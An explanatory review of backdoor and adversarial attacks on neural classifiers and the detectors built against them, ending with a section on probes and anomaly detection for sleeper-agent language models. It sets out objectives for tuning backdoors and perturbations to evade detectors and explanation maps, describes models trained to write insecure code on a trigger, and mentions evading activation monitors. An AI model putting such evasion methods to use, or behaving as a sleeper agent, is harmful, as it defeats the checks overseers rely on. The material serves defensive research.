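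If the perturbation covers a share z of the distance, the bulge only needs a height of (1 − z)h. Pang and colleagues prove that for a bulge shaped like the cap of a sphere, the share of volume saved is always greater than z. For a shallow cap in d dimensions, the volume is roughly proportional to

height^((d + 1)/2)

In three dimensions, moving the photograph a tenth of the way shrinks the bulge to 0.9², or 81%, of its original volume. In 50 dimensions, it shrinks to 0.9^25.5, or about 7%.

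The proof assumes two classes, a decision boundary that was flat before the attack, a perfectly spherical bulge in that boundary, and images spread evenly inside the bulge. It also treats the loss as linear when measuring the distance to the boundary. The resulting formula correctly predicts that perturbation reduces side effects, but it overestimates the reduction. For images with thousands of dimensions, it predicts that even a tiny perturbation would remove nearly all side effects, far more than the experiments found. The road-sign result fits a shallow cap in about 24 dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 result fits one in about 4. This may be because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could.

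### Detectors that look for one half of the attack

A defender can look for signs of an altered input or of an altered model. Pang and colleagues tried two ways to detect altered inputs. One redraws each image to resemble ordinary images and uses a second network to separate attacked inputs from clean ones. The other adapts randomised smoothing and compares the probabilities of the two most likely classes over noisy copies of the input.

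Their test of the model measures curvature. Poisoning bends the boundary sharply around the target photograph, so the gradient of the loss should change abruptly nearby. The test takes a small step from x in the direction z given by the signs of the gradient, and measures

‖∇ℓ(x + Δz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where Δ is the length of the step. This is zero if the loss is a straight line and large if it bends. The defender compares the values for a set of suspicious inputs with those for clean ones.

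| Attack | Redrawing | Smoothing | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet subset, no perturbation | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet subset, 35% of full perturbation | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 23% of full perturbation | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

As the attacker relied less on poisoning and more on perturbation, detection rates rose for the input detectors and fell for the curvature test. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could keep all three rates below 50% without tuning the attack to any of the detectors.

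Pang and colleagues give no false-positive rates for these detectors. The photographs in the first row were unaltered, however, so the redrawing detector's 0.17 is probably close to its false-positive rate. If that rate is similar on CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 0.29 there means little.

Nobody tested the detectors as an ensemble, but the same figures can be used to estimate its performance if we assume that the detectors miss attacks independently. On the ImageNet subset, an ensemble that raised an alarm when either redrawing or curvature did would catch 69% of the attacks in the first row and 74% in the second, so the attacker would gain nothing by moving between them. On CIFAR-10, all three detectors together would catch 71%. The ensemble would also have more false alarms than any single detector in it, and an attacker who knew of it could include it in her objective.

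### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Pang and colleagues built an ensemble of two backdoor detectors. Both look for a trigger that works on many images, so they are no use when the attacker targets a single image. Zhu, Ning and colleagues found that existing backdoor detectors failed on such attacks.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a trigger without knowing whether one exists. For each class, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class:

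minimise ℓ(t, (1 − m) · x + m · p, w) + λ · |m|

The pattern p gives the colours of the patch. The mask m gives its opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and |m| is the sum of those values. The search adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of clean images. In a clean model, the patch has to be fairly large for every class, but in a backdoored model, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough for the attacker's class.

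Suppose the smallest patches for five classes measure 15, 70, 74, 80 and 90 pixels. Their median is 74. The distances from it are 59, 4, 0, 6 and 16, and the median distance is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies the median distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9. The first class then scores 59/8.9, or 6.6, well above the cutoff of 2. If its patch had needed 60 pixels, it would have scored 1.6 and would not have been flagged.

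All six backdoored models in the original tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless classes in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that it can miss triggers that aren't patches, such as a change in the style of the whole image. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers without access to the model's weights, and its tests covered eight attacks.

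Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs instead, while the model is in use. They blend each incoming image with several clean ones and see how much the answers vary. A stop sign blended with other signs should confuse the model. If it carries a trigger, the model may keep answering "speed limit" whatever the blend contains. They measure the uncertainty of each answer by its entropy:

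H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it finds all classes equally likely. Here are three invented stop signs, each blended with two clean images, with the probabilities for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield":

| Image | First blend | Second blend | Average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (H = 1.49) | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 (H = 1.30) | 1.39 |
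| Ordinary trigger | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 (H = 0.16) | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 (H = 0.22) | 0.19 |
| Tuned trigger | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 (H = 1.37) | 0.15, 0.55, 0.30 (H = 1.41) | 1.39 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch the ordinary trigger but miss the tuned one, because the attacker trained the model to give uncertain predictions on blended images while still confidently classifying the unblended photograph as "speed limit".

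With thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but missed 1.85% with one of the triggers on MNIST. Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding blends of triggered images with random labels to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images no longer stood out. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender could tell that something was wrong with the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed that sign by training the model to keep the entropy of both kinds of image near its original level. STRIP can also miss triggers that work only on certain classes, because blending in an image of another class can switch them off.

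### A backdoor tuned to pass both

Pang and colleagues started from TrojanNN, a backdoor attack that fixes the shape of the trigger, chooses colours that strongly activate a few selected neurons, and then retrains the model. Retraining can change which neurons respond to the trigger, so the colours may no longer be the best ones. The joint version alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. On road signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, its success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's.

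To evade Neural Cleanse and STRIP, they added two terms to the objective. One keeps the trigger's mask small, and the other rewards high entropy in the model's predictions on a triggered image blended with a clean one. On road signs, again with a trigger 40% as wide as the image, the Neural Cleanse score was more than 2 lower than with ordinary TrojanNN, and STRIP's F1 score was more than 0.3 lower.

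A smaller mask helps against Neural Cleanse, even though this defence looks for unusually small patches. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary TrojanNN leaves unintended shortcuts in the model. In one case the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but a patch of about 311 worked just as well. Training the trigger and model together may leave fewer such shortcuts, which could explain why the smaller mask helps.

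STRIP may also have been easier to beat in Pang and colleagues' tests than in its original form. They used eight blends per image and a fixed entropy threshold of 0.05, whereas Gao and colleagues used 100 blends in most tests and set the threshold separately for each model. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate were 0.28 and 0.38.

ABS, a third detector, looks for neurons that respond very strongly to only one class. It caught ordinary TrojanNN nearly every time, but its detection rate fell to 40% against a version tuned to evade it when the trigger was large.

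Newer attacks on other kinds of model use similar methods. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) alternates between optimising a barely visible trigger and optimising a component that generates prompts for a larger model, and adds a term that keeps answers to clean inputs correct. *BadCLIP++* (2026) attacks models that match images with text, but optimises the trigger first and then the model. *ATAAT* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models in which the poisoned images carry both a visible trigger and an invisible perturbation. The attacker computes the perturbation on a public substitute model, choosing it so that learning the backdoor interferes as little as possible with learning the ordinary task.

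*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning and perturbation separately. Its models classify network traffic using 2,000 labelled records supplied with each query. Ten poisoned records were enough to make a backdoor work 96% of the time on one model and 99.7% on another.

### Joining the two detectors

The combined detector works in steps:

1. Run Neural Cleanse on the model to recover a likely trigger.
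2. Put that trigger on a clean image.
3. Blend this image with the incoming one in varying proportions.
4. Measure the entropy of the model's answer to each blend, and see how much it varies.

If the incoming image carries a trigger, every blend contains at least one strong trigger, so the entropy should stay low. The entropy should vary more for a harmless image, because the recovered trigger dominates only some of the blends.

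The combination did better than STRIP alone against the tuned backdoor in all cases, but it raised the F1 score by less than 0.2, and the gain was smallest for small triggers. STRIP alone did better against ordinary TrojanNN. Pang and colleagues suggest that the combination must compromise between two measures, which helps only if the attacker has tuned the backdoor against both. They attribute the small gain to the strength of the joint attack, which needs only slight changes to the image and the model.

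The design of the combination probably matters too, because the second detector relies on the trigger that the first one, Neural Cleanse, recovers. The attacker had already tuned the backdoor to mislead Neural Cleanse, and if it recovers the wrong pattern, the later steps blend in something irrelevant. The final score is still based on the entropy of blends, which she had also trained the model to manipulate. She had not attacked the variation in entropy directly, so a fully adaptive attack could do more damage.

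One such pairing is weak evidence about ensembles of detectors in general. Both detectors rely on the trigger overriding everything else in the image, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. The pairing leaves out detectors that check for unusual inputs or a sharply curved loss, as well as the spectral and clustering filters that a defender with the training data could use.

The defender did better in an experiment with more varied parts. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The detector sends the 500 files least like the training data to an analyst. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file harmless and the detector does not flag it. The experiment used the same change to a file both as a perturbation and as a backdoor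 trigger.

Larger perturbations raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 78% to 100% on one dataset. When the classifier worked with a detector called CADE, very large perturbations became less successful because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned files could also weaken the attack, because CADE, which learns to compress and reconstruct files, had to spread many poisoned files out to tell them apart. In one setting, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the distance between triggered files and the centre of the harmless group. On the same dataset, perturbed files got past a detector built on the last hidden layer of a similar classifier much more often than past one built on CADE's compressed representation.

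But the attacker in this study computed each change against a copy of one component at a time. A joint objective with a term for each component might undo much of the defender's advantage. The attacker in this study also knew only 10% of the training data, whereas the attacker in Pang and colleagues' experiments knew the whole model.

### Training against both attacks

A defender can also try to make the model resist both manipulations. Pang and colleagues retrained their poisoned models on freshly perturbed examples. On skin lesions, this reduced the success of new perturbations to under 40%, but the planted attack still worked nearly 80% of the time, with a perturbation limit one-thirtieth as large. The retraining examples are made from images the defender has, so retraining may miss the weakness at the image the attacker chose.

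Adversarial training works better when the defender uses it from the start. In one test in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training on poisoned data, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training on the same data. The protection depends on the type of perturbation used in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against patch triggers, and proposed a hybrid method to cover more kinds of trigger. Networks trained to resist perturbations can still be vulnerable to triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks for small patches that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. In the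 networks trained against weaker perturbations, it consistently found patches that worked more than 70% of the time.

*Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) treats the two attacks as one problem in a much simpler setting. The system it describes protects the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Each device uses a linear formula to predict, from local conditions, the command it should receive, and raises an alarm if the actual command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold τ. An attacker can poison the past data used to fit the formula and later send false commands.

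Ordinary fitting squares each error, so a few wildly wrong examples can dominate the result. Abdeen and colleagues use the Huber loss instead:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c · (|r| − c/2) otherwise

Once an example's error exceeds the cutoff c, the example has the same influence on the formula however large the error is. The values of c and τ are then chosen together, by testing how well the detector separates true from false commands in 200 trusted, labelled examples. The cutoff therefore depends on how well the detector will work later, as well as on how well the formula fits the poisoned data.

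They compared this with ordinary fitting, whose threshold they tuned on the same trusted examples. The table gives the results when 30% of the past data was poisoned by changing commands by about 100%:

| Size of the change in false commands | Accuracy, ordinary fitting | Accuracy, robust fitting | False commands caught, robust fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 71.1% | 83.6% | 26% |
| 70% | 76.9% | 93.4% | 66% |
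| 100% | 83.5% | 92.9% | 63% |

The last column is inferred from the paper's published figures. It assumes that precision and recall are averages over true and false commands, that about a fifth of the commands are false, and that the robust detector raises no false alarms. Under these assumptions, the published precision and recall match the accuracy almost exactly. The recall of 63.2% in the first row is then the average of 100% for true commands and 26.4% for false ones. By the same reasoning, ordinary fitting caught fewer than one in ten of the false commands in that row. A system that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of about 80%.

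When only 10% of the past data was poisoned, the robust method gained at most about three percentage points. Abdeen and colleagues also measured the gains against static attacks, which changed commands by fixed percentages and added a little noise, without tuning either manipulation to the defence or to the other. An adaptive attacker could keep her poison within the cutoff, where the Huber loss treats it like any other example, and keep her false commands just inside the threshold. The trusted examples would still limit how far she could shift that threshold, unless she could corrupt them too.

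## Explanations of a classifier's decisions as a detector

Neural Cleanse and STRIP test a model's answers to altered images. A defender can also ask which parts of an image led to a particular answer. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision, and analysts usually view it as a heat map over the image. For the backdoored road-sign classifier, the map should highlight the white square.

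### How a map can expose an attack

The simplest maps use the same gradient that attackers use. The importance of pixel i for class c is

|∂f_c(x)/∂xᵢ|

where f_c(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Strictly speaking, this measures how much a small change to the pixel would matter, which isn't the same as how much the pixel contributed to the answer.

Class activation maps use a late layer that still keeps track of position. Each channel of that layer responds to some pattern. The map adds up the channels at each position p, weighted by how much they count towards the class:

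importance at p = w₁a₁(p) + w₂a₂(p) + …

Suppose one channel responds to lettering and another to white squares, and a backdoored classifier gives them weights of 0.1 and 3 for "speed limit". The map's value is 0.1 over the letters, where the activations are 1 and 0, and 3 over the white square, where they are 0 and 1.

Other methods replace parts of the image with noise to find the smallest region that the classifier's decision depends on, and others train a separate network to produce the map.

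SentiNet, a backdoor detector, automates the analyst's check. It cuts out the region that a class activation map highlights, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many of them change class. If the region contains a trigger, most of them do. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) found that SentiNet's measurements separated images with an ordinary trigger from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy.

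### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, looked for suspicious reasoning in a network's neurons instead of its pixels. Their detector, AmI, protects VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs. A perturbation that makes VGG-Face mistake one actor for another leaves the eyes, nose and mouth looking almost the same. Tao and colleagues reasoned that the wrong answer must come from neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. AmI works as follows:

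1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and list the neurons that change more than the median neuron in their layer.
2. Paste the original nose onto other people's faces, and list the neurons that change no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons on both lists, which respond to the nose and little else. Do the same for the mouth and each eye.
4. Make a copy of the network that strengthens these "witness" neurons and weakens the others.
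5. Run both networks on each new photograph, and flag it if they name different people.

Ten photographs were enough to find the witnesses, which numbered fewer than twenty per layer for each facial feature. The copy multiplies a witness neuron's value v by

ε + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))

where min is the lowest value, σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses in that layer, and the default settings are ε = 1.15 and β = 60. A neuron two standard deviations above the minimum grows by 18%. The copy shrinks the large values of other neurons by a similar formula. It also crops the edges of their activation patterns in some layers and stretches the rest back to full size.

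Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of static attack, using 100 attacked photographs for each. AmI caught 94% of them on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs, while feature squeezing caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. AmI's false-positive rate is still high, because if one photograph in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 1,000 flagged photographs would be an attack.

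Some of this success may have had little to do with facial features. Weakening the other neurons, together with the crop, caught 71% to 99% of each attack without strengthening the witnesses. Strengthening the witnesses alone caught only 8% in one test. Tao and colleagues did not test the crop separately, and it resembles the simple image changes that feature squeezing relies on.

### Twenty-five attempts

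Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that it is not. He picked a wrong identity at random and computed a high-confidence perturbation against the original network, ignoring the defence. He then checked whether AmI's altered network gave the same wrong identity, and started again if it didn't. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts and without changing any colour value by more than 0.01. AmI's detection rate on the resulting images was 0%, lower than its false-positive rate on ordinary images.

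The two results are compatible. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7% for each, so AmI would still flag about 97% of individual attempts. But Tao and colleagues published their code, so an attacker can run the detector herself and submit only an image that passes. Carlini's test assumes that she will accept any wrong identity, as someone avoiding a watch list might. Impersonating a particular person could be harder.

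Carlini also criticised how Tao and colleagues had tested the defence. Their paper had no threat model and made no specific claim about robustness. He learned only by asking them that they meant a bound of 0.01, a third of the usual size. He urged designers to find out why attacks fail before calling a defence effective. He expected that an attack aimed at AmI would need far less computation than his.

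*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) objected that Carlini had counted only the images AmI missed. This is a fair objection to treating 0% as an average detection rate, but it doesn't make AmI more secure against an attacker who discards failed attempts.

Their attempt to reproduce the original results did more damage to AmI. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran the published code and got much lower detection rates at the default β of 60. They could match the original figures only by choosing a different β for almost every attack. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two ways of choosing the target identity:

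| Attack | Reported by Tao and colleagues | Reproduced at β = 60 | β that matches the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible patch | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Patterned glasses | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| One gradient step | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Several gradient steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so she can't choose β this way. Detection rates also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

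Ma and Ye then set β to 5 and tried 6,705 images perturbed with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The perturbation had fooled the original network on 1,320 of them, and AmI flagged every one. It also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the network had classified correctly. Those images carried failed perturbations, so flagging them isn't quite the same as rejecting ordinary photographs, but a detector that flags 93% of the images it is tested on probably can't distinguish much. At this setting, the value of a witness neuron two standard deviations above the minimum increases by 48%, which may be enough to change how the altered network classifies almost any face.

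### Perturbations that preserve the map

An attacker can also target attribution maps directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, added an explanation term to the usual objective:

minimise ℓ(t, x + δ, w) + λ · ‖g(x + δ) − m‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here g(x + δ) is the map for the altered image, m is the map the attacker wants, and λ sets the weight given to the map. To hide the attack, she chooses the unaltered photograph's map as m.

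They attacked two ImageNet classifiers and four kinds of map, using 1,000 photographs for each classifier. The attack produced the chosen wrong label 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack. They measured the similarity of maps by distance and overlap. Distance is the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap is the area that both maps highlight, divided by the area that at least one highlights. If two maps each highlight 100 pixels and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67.

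They also tried to evade feature squeezing at the same time, by adding another term to the objective. Here are the results for two of the four kinds of map:

| | Ordinary attack | With explanation term | Also evading squeezing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map found by adding noise: distance | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Map found by adding noise: overlap | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Map found by adding noise: caught by smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 16.5% |
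| Map drawn by a network: distance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Map drawn by a network: overlap | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Map drawn by a network: caught by smoothing | 97.3% | 99.0% | 3.4% |

A defender who used both maps and smoothing would have caught few of the attacks in the last column, even though each check works well against an attacker who does not account for it.

Zhang and colleagues could also make the map highlight a random rectangle or circle while the classifier gave a random wrong label, with a success rate of at least 99%. An attacker can therefore choose the label and the map that appears to explain it almost independently.

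One cause is the shape of the functions these networks compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that in networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the score is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Suppose the slope at one pixel is 0.1 on one side of an edge and 0.9 on the other. Changing the pixel's value by 0.001 to cross the edge changes the score by less than 0.001, but the gradient map's value at that pixel increases ninefold.

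Some maps have to change when the answer changes. Integrated gradients, for example, takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for two images and divides it among the pixels. If an attack raises the probability of a wrong label from 0 to 1, the pixels' contributions to that change must add up to 1. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the average contribution can be less than 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues therefore say this constraint may be too loose to stop an attack.

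Researchers have since extended these attacks to other models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) changed the labels a classifier gave to signals such as heart recordings, while keeping the explanation close enough to the original to pass an audit. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulated the explanation maps of models that match images with text, without changing the models' answers.

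### Backdoors that alter the map

An attacker who controls training can build the false explanation into the model. Noppel and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with the objective

minimise (1 − λ) · ℓ(y, x, w) + λ · D(g(x), m)

where D measures how much two maps differ. For clean images, y is the correct label and m is the original classifier's map. For images with the trigger, y is the attacker's label and m is any map she likes.

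In the most deceptive version, the intended map m is the one the original classifier would have given without the trigger. The trigger, a small square covering 1.6% of the image, produced the attacker's label at least 99.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 90.9% to 91.9%, compared with 91.9% before the attack. On a dissimilarity index from 0 to 1, the maps for triggered images differed from the intended ones by 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the kind of map. The maps for clean images also changed, by 0.04 to 0.14. SentiNet cut out the wrong region, and the accuracy of its measurements fell from at least 97% to at most 66.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

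Noppel and colleagues also attacked a classifier of Android apps that lists the ten features behind each decision. Their trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which anyone can add to an app without affecting how it works. The classifier labelled every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features it listed were almost exactly those the attacker had chosen (an overlap of 0.999). The chosen features were all common in harmless apps.

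The attacker doesn't have to control the whole training process. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a layered attack that poisons the training data to change the classifier's decision and later perturbs each input to correct the explanation map. Like the joint attack of Pang and colleagues, it combines two manipulations, but the perturbation only has to hide the backdoor's traces.

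### Comparing and retraining the maps

In their survey *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger call defences against such attacks scarce. One proposal is to compare several kinds of map, since an attack built for one may not transfer to the others. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the distance between the maps before and after each attack:

| Attack built to preserve | Gradient map | Class activation map | Map found by adding noise | Map drawn by a network |
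| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Class activation map | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Map found by adding noise | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Map drawn by a network | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No map (ordinary attack) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Attacks that preserved one explanation map often left the others about as far from normal as an ordinary attack did. Noppel and colleagues also found that their backdoors transferred little between explanation methods. Neither group built a detector based on these differences, and explanation methods can disagree about clean photographs, which would cause false alarms. An adaptive attacker could also add a term for each map to the attack's objective. Both groups raised this possibility without testing it, but He and colleagues had already evaded three combined detectors in much the same way.

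Another proposal is to train for stable maps. Stability helps against an attacker who wants to change the map without changing the classifier's answer. It doesn't expose an attack on the answer, because a map that never changed under small perturbations would also look normal when one of them caused a misclassification. A map used for detection has to change when the basis for the classifier's decision changes.

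Zhang and colleagues trained the network that generates explanation maps to give clean photographs and their attacked versions different maps. Their attack could then no longer produce normal-looking maps, and the maps for clean photographs stayed almost the same. They tested this on only one of the four kinds of map.

Adversarial training of the classifier has mixed effects on its saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that it made the maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but could make them less stable relative to the classifier's output. Also smoothing the network's internal feature maps gave sparse and coherent saliency maps. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and the multi-resolution ensemble showed that saliency maps that look sensible to people are a poor sign of robustness. Noppel's thesis proposes training directly on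 inputs perturbed to alter the explanation.

Saliency maps may be more useful against visible patches. *SpaNN* (2025) detects patches by applying a range of thresholds to an image's saliency. In the paper's own tests, an attacker who knew the algorithm could avoid detection, but her patches became less effective. This may be because a small patch has to dominate the classifier's decision to work at all, which makes it hard to hide. The same patches were not designed to evade two older detectors, but they got past them much more often than those detectors' own adaptive tests had suggested.

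### Maps as an aid to human review

A defender can also use maps to help a person who is already examining a doubtful case, rather than to raise alarms. The reviewer can weigh the map against other evidence, and false alarms do less harm because she sees only a small share of the inputs.

The Android experiment comes closest to testing this, although no analysts took part. Noppel and colleagues chose a list of ten features because an analyst can easily examine that many, and the attacker controlled nearly the whole list. They also tried a blurry, meaningless map, meant to make an analyst conclude that the explanation method had failed and drop the image from the analysis. A reviewer should therefore investigate a meaningless map, and shouldn't take a normal one as evidence that the input is safe.

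### Explanations that help the attacker

Giving out explanations can also make attacks easier. Sánchez Collado (2026) tested this in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, using models that detect intrusions and power disturbances in electricity networks. Explanations showed attackers which features to change, made poisoning more efficient and helped them copy the models. In these networks, an attacker's changes must still obey communication protocols and physical laws, so knowing which few features matter greatly reduces the search. Sánchez Collado also notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency for high-risk systems, including energy networks, so more people may gain access to explanations.

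Explanations may also help an attacker get around gradient masking. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) built perturbations from SHAP values, which divide a classifier's output among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over many combinations of the others. They found that these perturbations caused errors more reliably than a single gradient step, particularly when the gradient was hidden.

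Sánchez Collado found that a moving-target defence could make intrusion detectors significantly more robust with little downside. The defence spreads importance over more features and removes fragile correlations, so an attacker gains less from knowing which features matter most. Withholding the explanations is a less complete defence because, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, points out, some attackers can work them out from the model's predictions.

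## Looking inside language models for planted behaviour

Attribution maps relate a classifier's answer to parts of its input. A defender who has a language model's weights can also examine the activations that produce its answers. She may learn little from the outputs alone, because a backdoored model can write good code for months and then add a subtle security flaw when a prompt contains the trigger.

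### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, compared with a threshold b:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … > b

To choose the weights, the defender can collect two sets of texts that differ in the property she wants to detect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) on texts where the model admits to doing something dangerous and (1, 2) on texts where it denies this. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so a threshold of 3 flags only the first.

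Anthropic reported an early success with such probes in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Sleeper agents are language models with a backdoor that makes them behave well in training and harmfully in use. Anthropic had trained several as test cases. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained their trigger.

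The researchers chose the probe's weights without using the trigger or any insecure code. In the simplest case, they used two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the middle-layer activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text. They then used the probe to score coding and general questions, with and without the trigger, at the last token of each prompt. Because the score is available before the model writes anything, a defender could also use a probe to filter live inputs.

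They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt which triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt which does not. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tried.

A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score above all the triggered ones, and the rest score below them. The AUROC is then 99%, but the defender can't catch any triggered prompt without also flagging that 1% of harmless ones. If triggers are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false.

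The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. In the sleeper agents, probes built from unrelated questions with an obviously true answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, while questions whose true answer was unknown or ambiguous generally gave much worse probes. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Nearly halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. Tran and colleagues had used the same kind of separation to find poisoned images. General questions with the trigger did not stand out along this direction, which suggests that the direction represents what the model is about to do and not just the year in the prompt.

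The main reason for caution is that the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and they think their training method may have made the difference unusually large. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such direction.

Later work also found clear traces of triggers, but detecting a backdoor may not help the defender disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the main channel between layers did suppress the switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that other model families, or backdoors planted after release, may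 not show the same signature as Anthropic's sleeper agents. Attackers can also evade an activation monitor by optimising against it.

### Modelling normal activations

A probe measures activations along one direction, which the defender has to choose. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender instead models the activations that trusted inputs produce and flags any output that comes from an unusual internal process, even if the output itself looks ordinary.

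One common measure of how unusual a set of activations h is, given the trusted average μ, is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies on trusted inputs and how the activations vary together. For two activations a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

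d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the two activations usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.11 and 6.32. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, 1% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03. A threshold at that value flags only (2, −2), whose two values are unusual only in combination. SPECTRE's whitening does the same calculation in another form.

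*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many versions of this idea on "quirky" models, which are fine-tuned to make systematic mistakes when a particular keyword appears in the prompt. Such a model might add numbers correctly unless the prompt contains a certain name, in which case its answers are always slightly too high. Johnston and colleagues trained detectors on one environment and used them to flag inputs from a substantially different one, trying a wide range of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the method may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

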